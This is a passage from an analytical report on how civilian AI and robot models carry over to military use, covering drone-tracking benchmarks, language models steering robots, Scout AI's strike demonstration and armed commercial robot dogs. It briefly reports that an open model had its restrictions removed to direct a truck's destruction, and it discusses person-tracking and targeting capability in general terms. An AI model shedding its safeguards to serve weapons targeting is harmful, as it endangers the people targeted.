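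- *Reconstruct*: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and extract a flat map of the obstacles.
- *Localize*: work out where the drone is on that map from its current camera view.
- *Navigate*: plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls.
- *Detect*: find the person in the video feed, using a reference photo of their face, and draw a box around them in each frame.
- *Follow*: use the boxes to keep the person centred in view and at a steady distance.

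The models wrote a program for each sub-task, and Andon Labs ran the programs in simulation. Algorithms for all five sub-tasks already exist. The hard part is choosing suitable ones, adapting them to this drone and office, and making them work together. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, an online discussion of the benchmark, a reader said the sequence was too rigid. Andon Labs replied that models were very bad at choosing each movement themselves, and that drones controlled this way moved far too slowly to follow anyone.

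Andon Labs' staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, used coding agents to develop an algorithm for each sub-task, and the combined system completed the whole task on a real drone. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as the staff's algorithm. This baseline represents what a capable small team can do with current tools, and a specialist team could probably beat it.

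Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task, and Fable 5 did best. It passed the baseline at least once in ten runs on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline. Its average result passed the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks. Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, so it is less likely to have tuned Claude for the test.

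Counting only the best of ten runs makes a model look more reliable than it is, since a model that reaches the baseline in one run out of five has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten. Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. This lag matters a great deal if the model has to write new code on the spot, but less if there is time to prepare, because a developer with a good simulator could generate ten programs, test them all and fly only the best one.

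On the real drone, Fable 5's software detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline did, but it could not fly the drone between rooms. Errors in the 3D reconstruction caused errors in localization and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

Anthropic calls reconstruction the missing piece and expects that once a model can do it, the full task will suddenly become feasible. That may be too optimistic about reliability, because Fable 5's average result also fell short on a second sub-task. But the failure at reconstruction does little to prevent misuse. The human team's reconstruction algorithm already works, and a user with a floor plan or laser scan of the building may not need the model to make a map.

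The 15 models do not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, but a related test suggests that the gap has narrowed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Six models rank above Fable 5. But the score mainly reflects which rooms connect to which, and a drone also needs to locate a door frame to within a few centimetres.

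The flight tests were easy in other ways. The drone moved slowly, in one office with few people, and nobody tried to hide from it or bring it down. Andon Labs did not test it outdoors or in a large crowd. Slow flight is a limit of this set-up rather than of autonomous drones in general. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reports that a specialised autonomous drone won a major race against three former human world champions. However, the tests used a cheap, ordinary consumer drone, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*.

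### Finding and following a person

A program that finds a person in a drone's image and follows them at a steady distance works the same way whatever the reason for following. A mountain rescue team could use it to keep an injured walker in view until help arrives, and an army could use it to locate a person for an artillery crew. Anthropic describes the core job of a targeter in an intelligence agency as to "find and fix people and things", where "fix" means to pin down a location.

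Recognising a particular face is less neutral than the rest of the task. Rescuers searching a collapsed building want to find anyone alive, so a general person detector is enough. A reference photo is more useful to someone looking for one individual, such as a missing child, a suspect or an enemy commander. It would help less against ordinary soldiers, because the other side seldom has their photos and their faces are often covered or far away.

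Drone-Bench also leaves out the hardest part of lawful targeting, which is judging whom to attack. The user chooses the person to track, so the software never has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian or recognise that someone is surrendering. A high score would be evidence only that a model can build a tracking system. None of the tests in this section involved a weapon, although a general-purpose model has directed a live strike demonstration.

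### Steering one command at a time

Writing a program in advance works poorly when nobody can predict what the robot will encounter. The model then has to look, decide and act repeatedly, and its slowness becomes a problem. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 decisions a second. Without written reasoning, the models tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision. With one or two images to process, a decision usually took 5 to 15 seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 50 to 150 metres.

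In its tests of legged robots, the team paused the simulator between decisions to find out what the models could do if they were faster. Most still failed when they had to set the joints directly, and none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did better when they sent speed and turning commands to a ready-made walking policy, which most commercial robot dogs have. Simple aids also helped. On a ten-task subset of LIBERO, the simulated arm benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6 to 32 percent when the model had a movable cursor that reported the object under it and the object's distance.

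In informal trials on a real robot dog, no model completed one loop of an office corridor using vision alone. In one case, the robot caught its leg in a small bin and dragged the bin along after the model had judged that it was out of the way. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target and made the robot charge at the glass.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is considerably better at direct control. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five iterations. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that the model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It was too slow to control the walking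 of a four-legged robot, which required 50 commands a second, and the run lasted five seconds.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the company Toloka on a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 percent of trials of an object-selection task when it worked from camera images, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it could only choose among ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25 percent of trials of an easier task. Each episode with camera images cost about five dollars, which would be expensive for packing boxes but a minor expense for moving a suspected bomb.

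In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla's steering, accelerator and brakes on a course marked with cones, while a human supervisor stood ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got 49 percent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds, an average of 1.5 kilometres an hour. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45 percent on its third and last attempt. A supply vehicle moving at that speed would be an easy target, but the ability could be useful for moving vehicles around a depot.

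### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work in November. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

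GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking the robot to a goal. The other models also succeeded in every walking episode. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

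The pattern suggests that walking to a place and operating a simple device is closer to practical military use than handling cloth, cables or awkwardly shaped objects. The test was a simulation, so it can't show whether the robot would keep its footing on rubble. The learning method may apply more widely than the scores. Practice left the model's parameters unchanged and produced only text files, so a user could copy them to every robot of the same type without fine-tuning.

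### General models and VLAs together

A general model can also supervise a VLA, accepting, editing or replacing each action it proposes. Berman and colleagues tested this with MolmoAct, an open VLA. On LIBERO's standard tasks, the combination did far better than the general models alone, whose best success rate was 5.5 percent, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview lowered MolmoAct's success rate more than some weaker models did because it overrode good actions too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several supervisors succeeded some of the time, and Mythos Preview did best.

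Supervision therefore seems most useful when the trained policy faces tasks it cannot handle well, as a civilian policy often would in military use. Newer models may supervise better. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48 percent of trials on part of RoboDojo, another benchmark, though that figure alone does not show how much each model contributed. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a general model alone understates what it can do with a competent controller, and commercial robot dogs usually come with such a controller.

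## Field demonstrations and trials in the United States and Ukraine

The tests by Anthropic and Andon Labs did not involve weapons. In February 2026, Scout AI, a defence start-up in Sunnyvale, California, presented a demonstration in which a general-purpose AI model directed the destruction of a truck. The demonstration is the clearest public case of a civilian model adapted for weapons use. The evidence on humanoid robots is much weaker, and in the best-known case it contradicts the manufacturer's claims.

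### Scout AI and the blue truck

Scout AI's system, Fury, takes orders in ordinary language. *An AI brain to control an army of robots* gives an example: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation." The magazine WIRED reported in February that an open model with more than 100 billion parameters, "with its restrictions removed", interpreted the order, while models with about 10 billion parameters ran on the vehicles. The mission ended with the truck destroyed.

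To carry out an order like this, the system has to choose the machines, plan a route for the ground vehicle, send drones to the right area, recognise the truck, attack it and report back. When it released the video, Scout AI (2026) said that Fury had turned a commander's objective into coordinated actions by one ground vehicle and several drones, using real hardware with no scripts and no manual control.

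The division between large and small models suits the limits of on-board computing. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory and one with 10 billion needs 20. The larger model would need several data-centre processors, but the smaller one would fit on a computer like the Jetson AGX Thor that Xu and colleagues tested. An army could therefore keep the large model at a base and use it to give each vehicle its task before the enemy jams the radio link. After that, the small models would have to operate without the large one. If the truck had driven off by then, they would have to decide whether to search for it, wait or give up.

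Fury's civilian component is its general backbone, a large model that reads a request, makes a plan and calls other programs, much as such models do for office workers. Its developer's restrictions did not prevent this use, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse requests. The demonstration does not show whether the software that moves the vehicles also came from a civilian model.

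According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, the orchestrator that assigns tasks in Fury reads the documentation of the machines it commands. General models used the Tello drone's command list in much the same way. Older autonomy software instead relies on rules that engineers write by hand for each situation. An army with ten types of drone from ten makers might be able to add an eleventh by supplying its manual. But if the manual doesn't specify whether an altitude is measured from the ground or from sea level, a model that guesses wrongly over terrain 300 metres above sea level will be off by 300 metres.

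Scout AI is also collecting data that civilian laboratories lack, using recordings made on a military base. *Swarm control* describes how its engineers review them. Testers speak their comments aloud during a field test, and a cloud tool from the company Nominal stores the transcripts and lines them up with the video and the vehicle's sensor readings. If a tester remarks that the vehicle stopped for tall grass, an engineer can find those seconds and correct the label. Collin Otis, Scout AI's co-founder and technology chief, says the tool shortens the cycle of collecting data, training and testing. The data may matter more in the long run than the strike itself, because even π0.5 needed hundreds of hours of recordings from the right type of robot, and a military vehicle will probably need its own.

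Scout AI has an $11 million Pentagon contract for Ox, its command-and-control software for autonomous ground vehicles, and has raised $100 million to develop Fury. The contract shows that the Pentagon wants Ox, but not that any unit uses it.

Critics doubt that such systems are reliable enough for combat, and one filmed success is little evidence that they are. A system that works half the time needs only about two attempts, on average, to produce a successful video. A mission might require six steps: understanding the order, driving to the launch point, launching the drones, searching the area, recognising the truck and hitting it. If the system performs each step correctly 95 percent of the time, it will complete about 74 percent of missions (0.95 to the sixth power).

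The kind of failure matters more than the overall failure rate. If a drone can't find the truck, its owner loses at most the drone, but if it picks the wrong truck, it may kill the people inside. An exploding drone also can't try again after a mistake, as the robot dog could after charging at a reflection in a glass door.

The order in the example also made the task easier than many real ones because it specified the truck's colour, distance and direction. But "500 meters east of the airfield" is ambiguous, since runways are often more than two kilometres long and the spot depends on where the measurement starts. A soldier would probably ask for clarification. Judging Fury's reliability would require knowing how often it does so too, how it behaves when two blue trucks are present, and how many runs failed for each success.

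### Did the Phantom reach Ukraine?

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, makes a humanoid robot called the Phantom. The company began in 2024 with plans for factories and warehouses. Over the course of 2025, the whole company turned to defence, along with its robot. At least two employees left because of the change, according to a former employee quoted in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026).

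The first model, the Phantom MK-1, is 175 centimetres tall, weighs 79 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms, according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. The report also noted that Foundation was breaking with the large robot makers that had pledged not to arm their machines.

In February 2026, Foundation said it had sent two of these robots to Ukraine to test them on supply runs and reconnaissance. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, which added that the US government had backed the tests and that Ukrainian officials had taken part. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* also reported that tests in Ukraine had begun.

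The journalist Craig Smith, who accompanied Foundation's team, says the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, has since said by email that he had not meant to claim that a demonstration took place. Focal News reported all three statements in November.

The denial is more credible than the claim. Focal News' article has no byline, so its conclusions deserve limited weight, but it cites a named witness and an organisation in a position to know about an official trial. LeBlanc also concedes a good deal in the email, though without quite saying that the robots stayed out of Ukraine. A private test without Brave1's knowledge is conceivable. Foundation could settle the matter by naming the place, date and unit involved.

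The number of news reports that mention the trial is poor evidence that it happened, because most of them got their information from the same company. Ten days after Focal News published its article, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) again reported the trial as fact, citing a Ukrainian news agency that had cited Foundation. It said the tests had shown that the robot needed stronger joints, a longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall, all of which Foundation could have learned from outdoor tests in California.

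Accounts of the supposed tests also conflict. InternetUA describes non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. In June, Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which summarises a BBC article, reported Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, as saying that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. Pathak said the US military's pilot project covered only handling weapons, not firing them. The summary also says the MK-1 can't stand up again after falling and has no weatherproofing or battery, whereas InternetUA mentions a short battery life. If the summary is right about the battery, the robot would have needed a power cable to make a supply run.

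### The $24 million contract

In April 2026, the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo announced that Foundation had just won a $24 million Pentagon contract. Semafor also reported a deal of that size, but according to Focal News, federal spending records show no such award to Foundation. In February, *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a larger total than Focal News found, based on a television station's review of federal data.

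| Amount | What it is supposed to cover | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $24 million | One new Pentagon contract for Foundation | Fox Business, April 2026 |
| At least $18 million | Contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy | NBC Bay Area's review of federal data, February 2026 |
| $3.22 million | Four contracts held by Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics | Federal records cited by Focal News, November 2026 |

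Much of the confusion probably stems from Boardwalk, a small robotics company that Foundation bought a few months after starting up. Boardwalk had worked closely with the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit laboratory in Florida known for its humanoids. According to Focal News, a year before the television announcement IHMC had secured a contract of roughly the same size as the disputed one.

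When WIRED asked Foundation about its contracts, the company gave details of five, two inherited from Boardwalk and three obtained through IHMC. WIRED concluded that Foundation did not appear to have won any new government money on its own. Boardwalk's $3.22 million is about 13 percent of the announced sum. The larger totals make sense if they include work that IHMC won and shared with its partner. In that case the money is real and the Pentagon is interested in humanoids, but the contracts are little evidence of what it thinks of the Phantom.

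None of these figures is for a purchase of robots for soldiers to use. According to InternetUA, it is unclear whether the early research deals will lead to large supply contracts.

### Loading a mortar

Foundation has shown the MK-1 loading mortar shells. A trained crew fires several rounds a minute, but Focal News reported that the robot failed to complete the task within 15 minutes during a visit in July 2026.

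The failure is consistent with the limits of current robots. To load a mortar, a robot has to grip a heavy, smooth shell, line it up with a tube only slightly wider, and let go at the right moment. The best civilian humanoids still struggle with similar tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. Simple grippers are better at precise insertion, so the robot may not need a human shape. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a laundry-robot company, watched a video of the demonstration and said an automatic turret would do the job.

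The Phantom learns such tasks much as civilian robots do. In *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* (Corbyn), a BBC reporter goes to see a robot soldier and finds the Phantom handling coloured children's blocks. Pathak explained that the company needed data from the robot interacting with its environment. The blocks give the robot practice in gripping and stacking, and the company can use the same recordings for military and civilian customers.

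A newer control system, Cortex II, learns from watching people, and Foundation says 60 demonstrations may be enough for one operation. This is believable because developers of civilian VLAs have adapted models with about 50. If each recording takes two minutes, a team could collect 60 in two hours. But 60 is only the amount of data needed for training, and a policy trained on 60 clean recordings of a shell going into a tube may not recover when the shell slips. No one can compare the Phantom with the civilian robots until Foundation publishes success rates, ideally from tests outdoors and in the rain.

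The company unveiled the Phantom MK-2 in November 2026. It can carry up to 91 kilograms, more than four times as much as the MK-1, and is protected against rain and dust. Pathak says the simpler design halved the cost of materials and parts. Initial production should begin in early 2027. NewsNation had reported a target of 10,000 robots within the following year, so the company is far behind its original plan. It was also late paying its employees in late October, according to a 36Kr report cited by InternetUA.

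Pathak remains optimistic. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) gives the forecast as 2027 at the earliest. Pathak told WIRED that Foundation was exploring weapons for the robot and would probably unveil something within a couple of months. InternetUA reports that Foundation supports military use only if a person makes the final decision to use force. That condition would be easier to meet on a supply run than inside a building, where thick walls can block the radio signal to the person in charge.

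### How far away are humanoid soldiers?

The best military case for humanoids is for entering buildings. A roboticist who knows Foundation told WIRED that soldiers still die making the first entry through a door, and that it was surprising humanoids were not already in the field, given how close they were to feasible. Stairs, door handles and narrow corridors suit a human body. A robot with that shape could in principle also use existing vehicles, tools and weapons without redesign.

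Other experts disagree about how close this is. Robert Griffin, an IHMC scientist who advised Boardwalk, told WIRED that it was hard to separate what humanoids can do now from what they might do one day. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at MIT, expects it to take more than a decade for them to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. A combat humanoid would have to climb stairs covered in rubble and get through blocked doors. Brooks estimates that going from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment always takes at least ten years. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, also told Focal News that the gap was a decade or more.

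The ten-year rule comes from a period when engineers built each robot skill separately, and development has sped up since then. Apptronik's humanoid, for example, has already reached trials on car production lines. The rule could therefore be much too cautious for simple indoor jobs. It is more persuasive for clearing buildings, where a robot would face unfamiliar rooms, damaged stairs and people trying to stop it, all at once. Laboratory tests have covered human opposition the least of these three conditions.

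The disagreement also depends on what counts as a humanoid soldier. A remotely controlled robot that opens a door and sends back pictures needs little autonomy, because its operator makes the decisions. It needs only good balance and a radio link. If this is what Foundation means by deployment in 2027, the forecast is bold but not absurd. A robot that searches a building by itself and decides who inside is a threat is much further off.

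### An Army contest and an Air Force award

The US military's interest in humanoids predates the current AI boom. Its research agency, DARPA, funded large humanoid contests between 2012 and 2015. The Army now runs a contest called xTechHumanoid, which WIRED describes as funding technology for "militarized humanoid capabilities". It received 103 applications, and nine teams gave demonstrations at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. Five won.

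These numbers are better evidence of supply than of use. More than a hundred teams thought they had something to offer, and about one in eleven reached the demonstration stage. Prize money lets an army look at many ideas cheaply without promising to buy any. An order for robots, with a delivery date and a budget for spare parts, would be much stronger evidence that soldiers expect to use them.

The Air Force has made an award for using Digit to inspect aircraft. Agility Robotics developed the robot for warehouses, where it carries plastic bins between shelves and conveyor belts. Inspection is a sensible first military job because hangars have flat floors and good lighting, there is no enemy fire, and the robot mostly has to walk around an aircraft and point a camera at it. This relies more on recognition than on skilled movement, and recognition is the ability that transfers best from civilian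 training. If the robot misses a crack, a mechanic can still find it, provided that the robot's check is in addition to the human one.

The need for legs is less clear, since a wheeled robot or a small drone can also carry a camera around an aircraft, and neither will fall against the wing. It is also unclear from the award how much of Digit's warehouse software would remain in use. The walking controller could probably stay as it is, since a hangar floor is much like a warehouse floor, but the program for picking up bins would not help.

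Some civilian-style robot AI is entering the defence industry through its factories. *‘Not Folding Towels at Holiday Inn’* (Konrad, 2026) describes Nidus, a New York start-up that raised $30 million for robot arms that work for defence manufacturers. Nidus began with wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through vehicles and aircraft, and took at least $1 million in orders within four months.

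Konrad tried to steer one of the robot arms to grip a wire about three inches from its end and guide the bare tips straight onto a rotating wheel. Repeating this task many times produces demonstrations, like those civilian developers collect for laundry folding, although wire is stiffer than cloth and the tolerances are smaller. An arms supplier uses the robot in a building much like any other factory, and soldiers receive only the finished harness.

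No army has fielded a household or warehouse action model in any of these cases. Scout AI adapted a general model, Foundation is developing its own control system, the Air Force award is for inspection work using a warehouse robot's body, and Nidus serves manufacturers. An army could be using such a model without announcing it, but a developer that had sold one would have good commercial reasons to announce the sale, as Foundation's publicity shows.

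### Wheeled robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has its own plans for combat humanoids. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) reported in July that the country might have just approved them, but argued that short-term costs and technical limits favour much simpler wheeled machines that factories can mass-produce.

The case for uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) over humanoids is strongest for supply runs, which are one of the main jobs of UGVs. A UGV is stable when it stops, even with its power off, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing or lie down. A low vehicle is also harder to see than a walking figure. A UGV carries its cargo on a platform, so it doesn't need hands, which are the least reliable part of a humanoid. Simple vehicles are also cheap enough to lose, which matters on a road that enemy drones watch all day, where an army may have to send several to be sure that one arrives.

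A humanoid would have to do something that a vehicle cannot, such as carry a box of ammunition up the stairs of a damaged building. Even then, it may be cheaper for a vehicle to bring the box to the door and a soldier to carry it up. The MK-2's claimed capacity of 91 kilograms would be more impressive on a staircase than on a road, where a vehicle could carry the load.

The success of UGVs is weak evidence about robot foundation models, because soldiers steer many of these vehicles by remote control, using a camera image and a handheld controller. Others may follow a stored route by satellite positioning or return along their own track when the signal fails, and ordinary software can do both without a learned policy. The number of completed missions also doesn't show how much of the driving relied on learned autonomy. A vehicle that drives nine kilometres by itself and needs help with the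 last one counts as one mission, as does a vehicle that a soldier steers the whole way.

Better evidence would be records of how much of each trip the vehicle drove without human control and how often a person had to take over. Developers of self-driving cars have long recorded such interventions. Details of the vehicle's software would also help, since a vehicle can drive itself using hand-written rules, without a civilian foundation model. If the records showed long drives under jamming, on routes without a stored track, that would make a learned navigation policy a much more likely explanation.

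Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles are a promising place for civilian navigation models. They already accept simple steering commands, so a developer could add a policy that outputs waypoints without designing a new robot. GNM was trained on only 60 hours of driving. Ten remotely controlled vehicles, each driven two hours a day, could record that much in three days, and the recordings would include mud, craters and bad camera images that civilian datasets lack. The drivers would have to save the video together with their steering commands, which armies may not do when their main aim is to deliver ammunition.

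## Commercial robots in Chinese and Russian military records

The Chinese army shows its robots on television, but Unitree Robotics, which made some of them, denies having supplied any. Wang Xingxing founded the company in Hangzhou in 2016. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Unitree had sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in the previous year. Its Go2 robot dog costs $1,600.

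Films and purchasing records are good evidence that commercial robot bodies have reached the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They contain much less information about how the robots got there and almost none about the AI on board.

### The armed dog in Cambodia

In May 2024, the PLA took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, an annual exercise with Cambodia. They weighed about 15 and 50 kilograms, according to the defence publisher Janes, which cited the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The lighter one could run for two to four hours and send live video to a command post. *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, includes an image of a dog with a QBZ-95 rifle leading an assault into a building.

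The evidence that Unitree made the armed dog is unusually strong. The company's name was visible on the robot in the video, as the NZ Herald reported at the time. The research firm Kharon, which investigated Unitree's military ties in 2025, identified the dogs in CCTV's footage as the company's B1 model. OODA Loop's *Gun-toting robot dog fetches attention at Chinese military drills* said only that the robot appeared to be Unitree's.

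The NZ Herald also described the dog as remote-controlled. In the best-documented case, therefore, a soldier controls a commercial robot body fitted with a military rifle. CCTV said the lighter dog could plan its own routes, but conventional robot software has done that for years, so the claim is not evidence of a foundation model.

### Later exercises and the Robot Wolf

In April 2025, the PLA released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". In it, a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target, and a close-up then shows the Go2 logo. Kharon treats the armed robot and the one in the close-up as the same machine, which is the natural reading. But the two shots may show different robots, so the logo is better evidence that the PLA had a Go2 than that the Go2 fired the rifle.

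*Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), published by Shiv Nadar University in India, has the fullest list of exercises. The list has nine entries from September 2024 to April 2026, all from the PLA's Western Theatre Command, which faces India. Soldiers used robot dogs to carry supplies, scout at an altitude of 5,300 metres, clear mines and, in one test, project disorienting sound at hidden targets.

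Younten's conclusion that the robots are now standing doctrine in every major army formation in the region is stronger than the list supports. One of those formations, the 77th Group Army, is on the list because of a single brigade's drill in February 2026. Younten also acknowledges that the sources are Chinese state media and official military accounts, and that many ordinary units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems.

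Only two of the nine entries name Unitree. One is a supply exercise in January 2025, for which the table lists the Go2 but the text describes larger B1-class robots carrying 25 to 40 kilograms. The other is a drill in March 2025, in which the Go2 carried supplies and scouted while a different machine, the Robot Wolf, carried the rifle.

The Robot Wolf has since become the main armed robot in Chinese publicity. In 2026, Kharon traced it to Wuba Intelligent Technology, which belongs to a state-owned defence group. CCTV footage from March 2026 shows soldiers practising urban warfare with it, and the broadcaster said the robot could carry grenade launchers and miniature missiles. Kharon found only an indirect link to Unitree through Baweitong, a transport technology firm that signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree a month later.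 This shared partner is not evidence that the Wolf contains Unitree's parts or software.

| Date | Occasion | Robot | How observers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Exercise with Cambodia | Unitree B1 with rifle | Unitree's name on the body |
| March 2025 | Drill in southern Xinjiang | Unitree Go2; Robot Wolf with rifle | Younten, from Chinese state media |
| April 2025 | PLA publicity video | Unitree Go2 | Logo in a close-up |
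| July 2025 | Training at a Chongqing college | Two Unitree dogs, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher | Kharon, from the college's online post |
| December 2025 | Drill in Tibet, above 4,300 metres | Armed robot dogs | No maker named in Younten's list |
| March 2026 | Urban warfare training | Robot Wolf | CCTV named it; Kharon traced the maker |

In the Chongqing case, students and staff at a vocational college prepared the demonstration with a military training team. The case shows how easy it is to arm a commercial robot dog, but it is weak evidence about what equipment regular units have.

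Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *China's War Wolves*, argue that such robots show how China turns commercial innovation into combat power and are not propaganda props. A defence company makes the Wolf, so its parts and design methods could come from commercial innovation even if the finished robot does not. Martina gives an example of how quickly such know-how spreads. Ben Katz, a researcher at MIT, published a thesis on the *actuators* (motor units that drive the joints) of a small robot dog, and within six months he found Chinese copies for sale online.

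Unitree is a civilian company, but its cheap robots draw on the same body of open research, some of it funded by the US Army. Wang cited MIT's work in a 2016 master's thesis and listed defence among the possible applications. Another country's army has since mounted a rifle on one of Unitree's robots.

Chinese companies also build robot dogs as weapons from the start. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, describes one armed with four anti-tank missiles and designed for export, which a state-linked firm showed in Riyadh in February 2026. As such products become available, armies have less reason to arm civilian robot dogs, although those cost much less to replace.

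### Did Unitree sell to the army?

Unitree has denied military business several times, but its denials differ in scope. In 2024 it denied supplying the PLA (ThePrint, 2024, citing the *Financial Times*). In August 2025 it said that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026). In a broader denial, it told The Wire China that it has no business with "military-affiliated parties".

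That last denial is hard to reconcile with Chinese procurement records. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, is affiliated with the military in any ordinary sense. It has a long history of weapons research, and in documents from December 2022 it gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology".

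Unitree's narrower denial has not been disproved. Kharon did not find a contract between Unitree and a PLA unit, and said it remained unclear how the army had acquired the dogs used in its exercises. Younten writes that Unitree "confirmed" supplying PLA formations through universities, but Unitree didn't answer Kharon's questions about those sales and has publicly said the opposite. Its silence is hard to interpret because China tightened its rules on publishing military information in March 2025. Austin Wang, a RAND researcher, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose details of the PLA's use even if it knew them.

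Universities buy robots often enough that most of their purchases may have no military purpose. Sun found in Unitree's share prospectus that research and education brought in 73.6 percent of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Even a laboratory with a defence licence may use its robot dog to teach undergraduates.

Sun argues more broadly that Unitree did not need to seek out the army, because tax breaks, state-backed investment, university purchasing and seats on standards committees draw successful companies into military supply without any direct order. This plausibly explains how a robot could get from a civilian factory to a weapons laboratory. But Sun also counts the lack of any reference to the military in the 364-page prospectus as evidence for this explanation, and a company with no military business would leave it out too.

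Resale could explain some of the footage just as simply. An officer, a contractor or a college can buy a Go2 from a shop and bolt a rifle mount to it. US Marines did something similar in autumn 2023, when they attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and fired it remotely. The US Army had also sought two Unitree robot dogs because it could not find enough suitable American ones. (Martina calls them Go2s, but the official waiver record, *Two (2) Unitree Robotics Go1 EDU Quadrupedal Robots*, lists the older model.) The Marines' test does not show that Unitree had agreed to arm the US military, and the same caution applies to a Chinese video.

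Some PLA units have asked for Unitree robot dogs by name. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, report reviewing procurement documents that requested them. These documents are better evidence of deliberate purchasing than a logo in a video, but they don't establish that Unitree sold to the PLA directly, because any dealer with stock could fill the order.

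A newer case would be harder to explain as resale. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported in August that an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W had appeared in joint drills in Mongolia a few weeks before the robot's unveiling. If the identification is right, someone probably obtained the machine from Unitree or a close partner, because it was not yet on sale. But another company could have built a similar four-wheeled robot dog. Ruling that out would take more than a general resemblance, such as a serial number that Unitree could match to the first buyer.

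In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing is an official judgement about the company's ties to China's defence industry, not a record of a particular sale.

### The Russian dog with a rocket launcher

Russia displayed an armed robot dog almost two years before the Cambodian exercise. In August 2022, the state news agency RIA Novosti filmed it with a rocket launcher on its back at Army-2022, a defence fair near Moscow. The agency said the robot could shoot at targets, transport weapons and deliver medicine.

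A black fabric suit covered the robot's body and hid any label. Social media users and *PC Magazine* recognised the shape of Unitree's Go1, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022). Chen Li, a co-founder of Unitree, told the newspaper that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military uses. The company said it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers.

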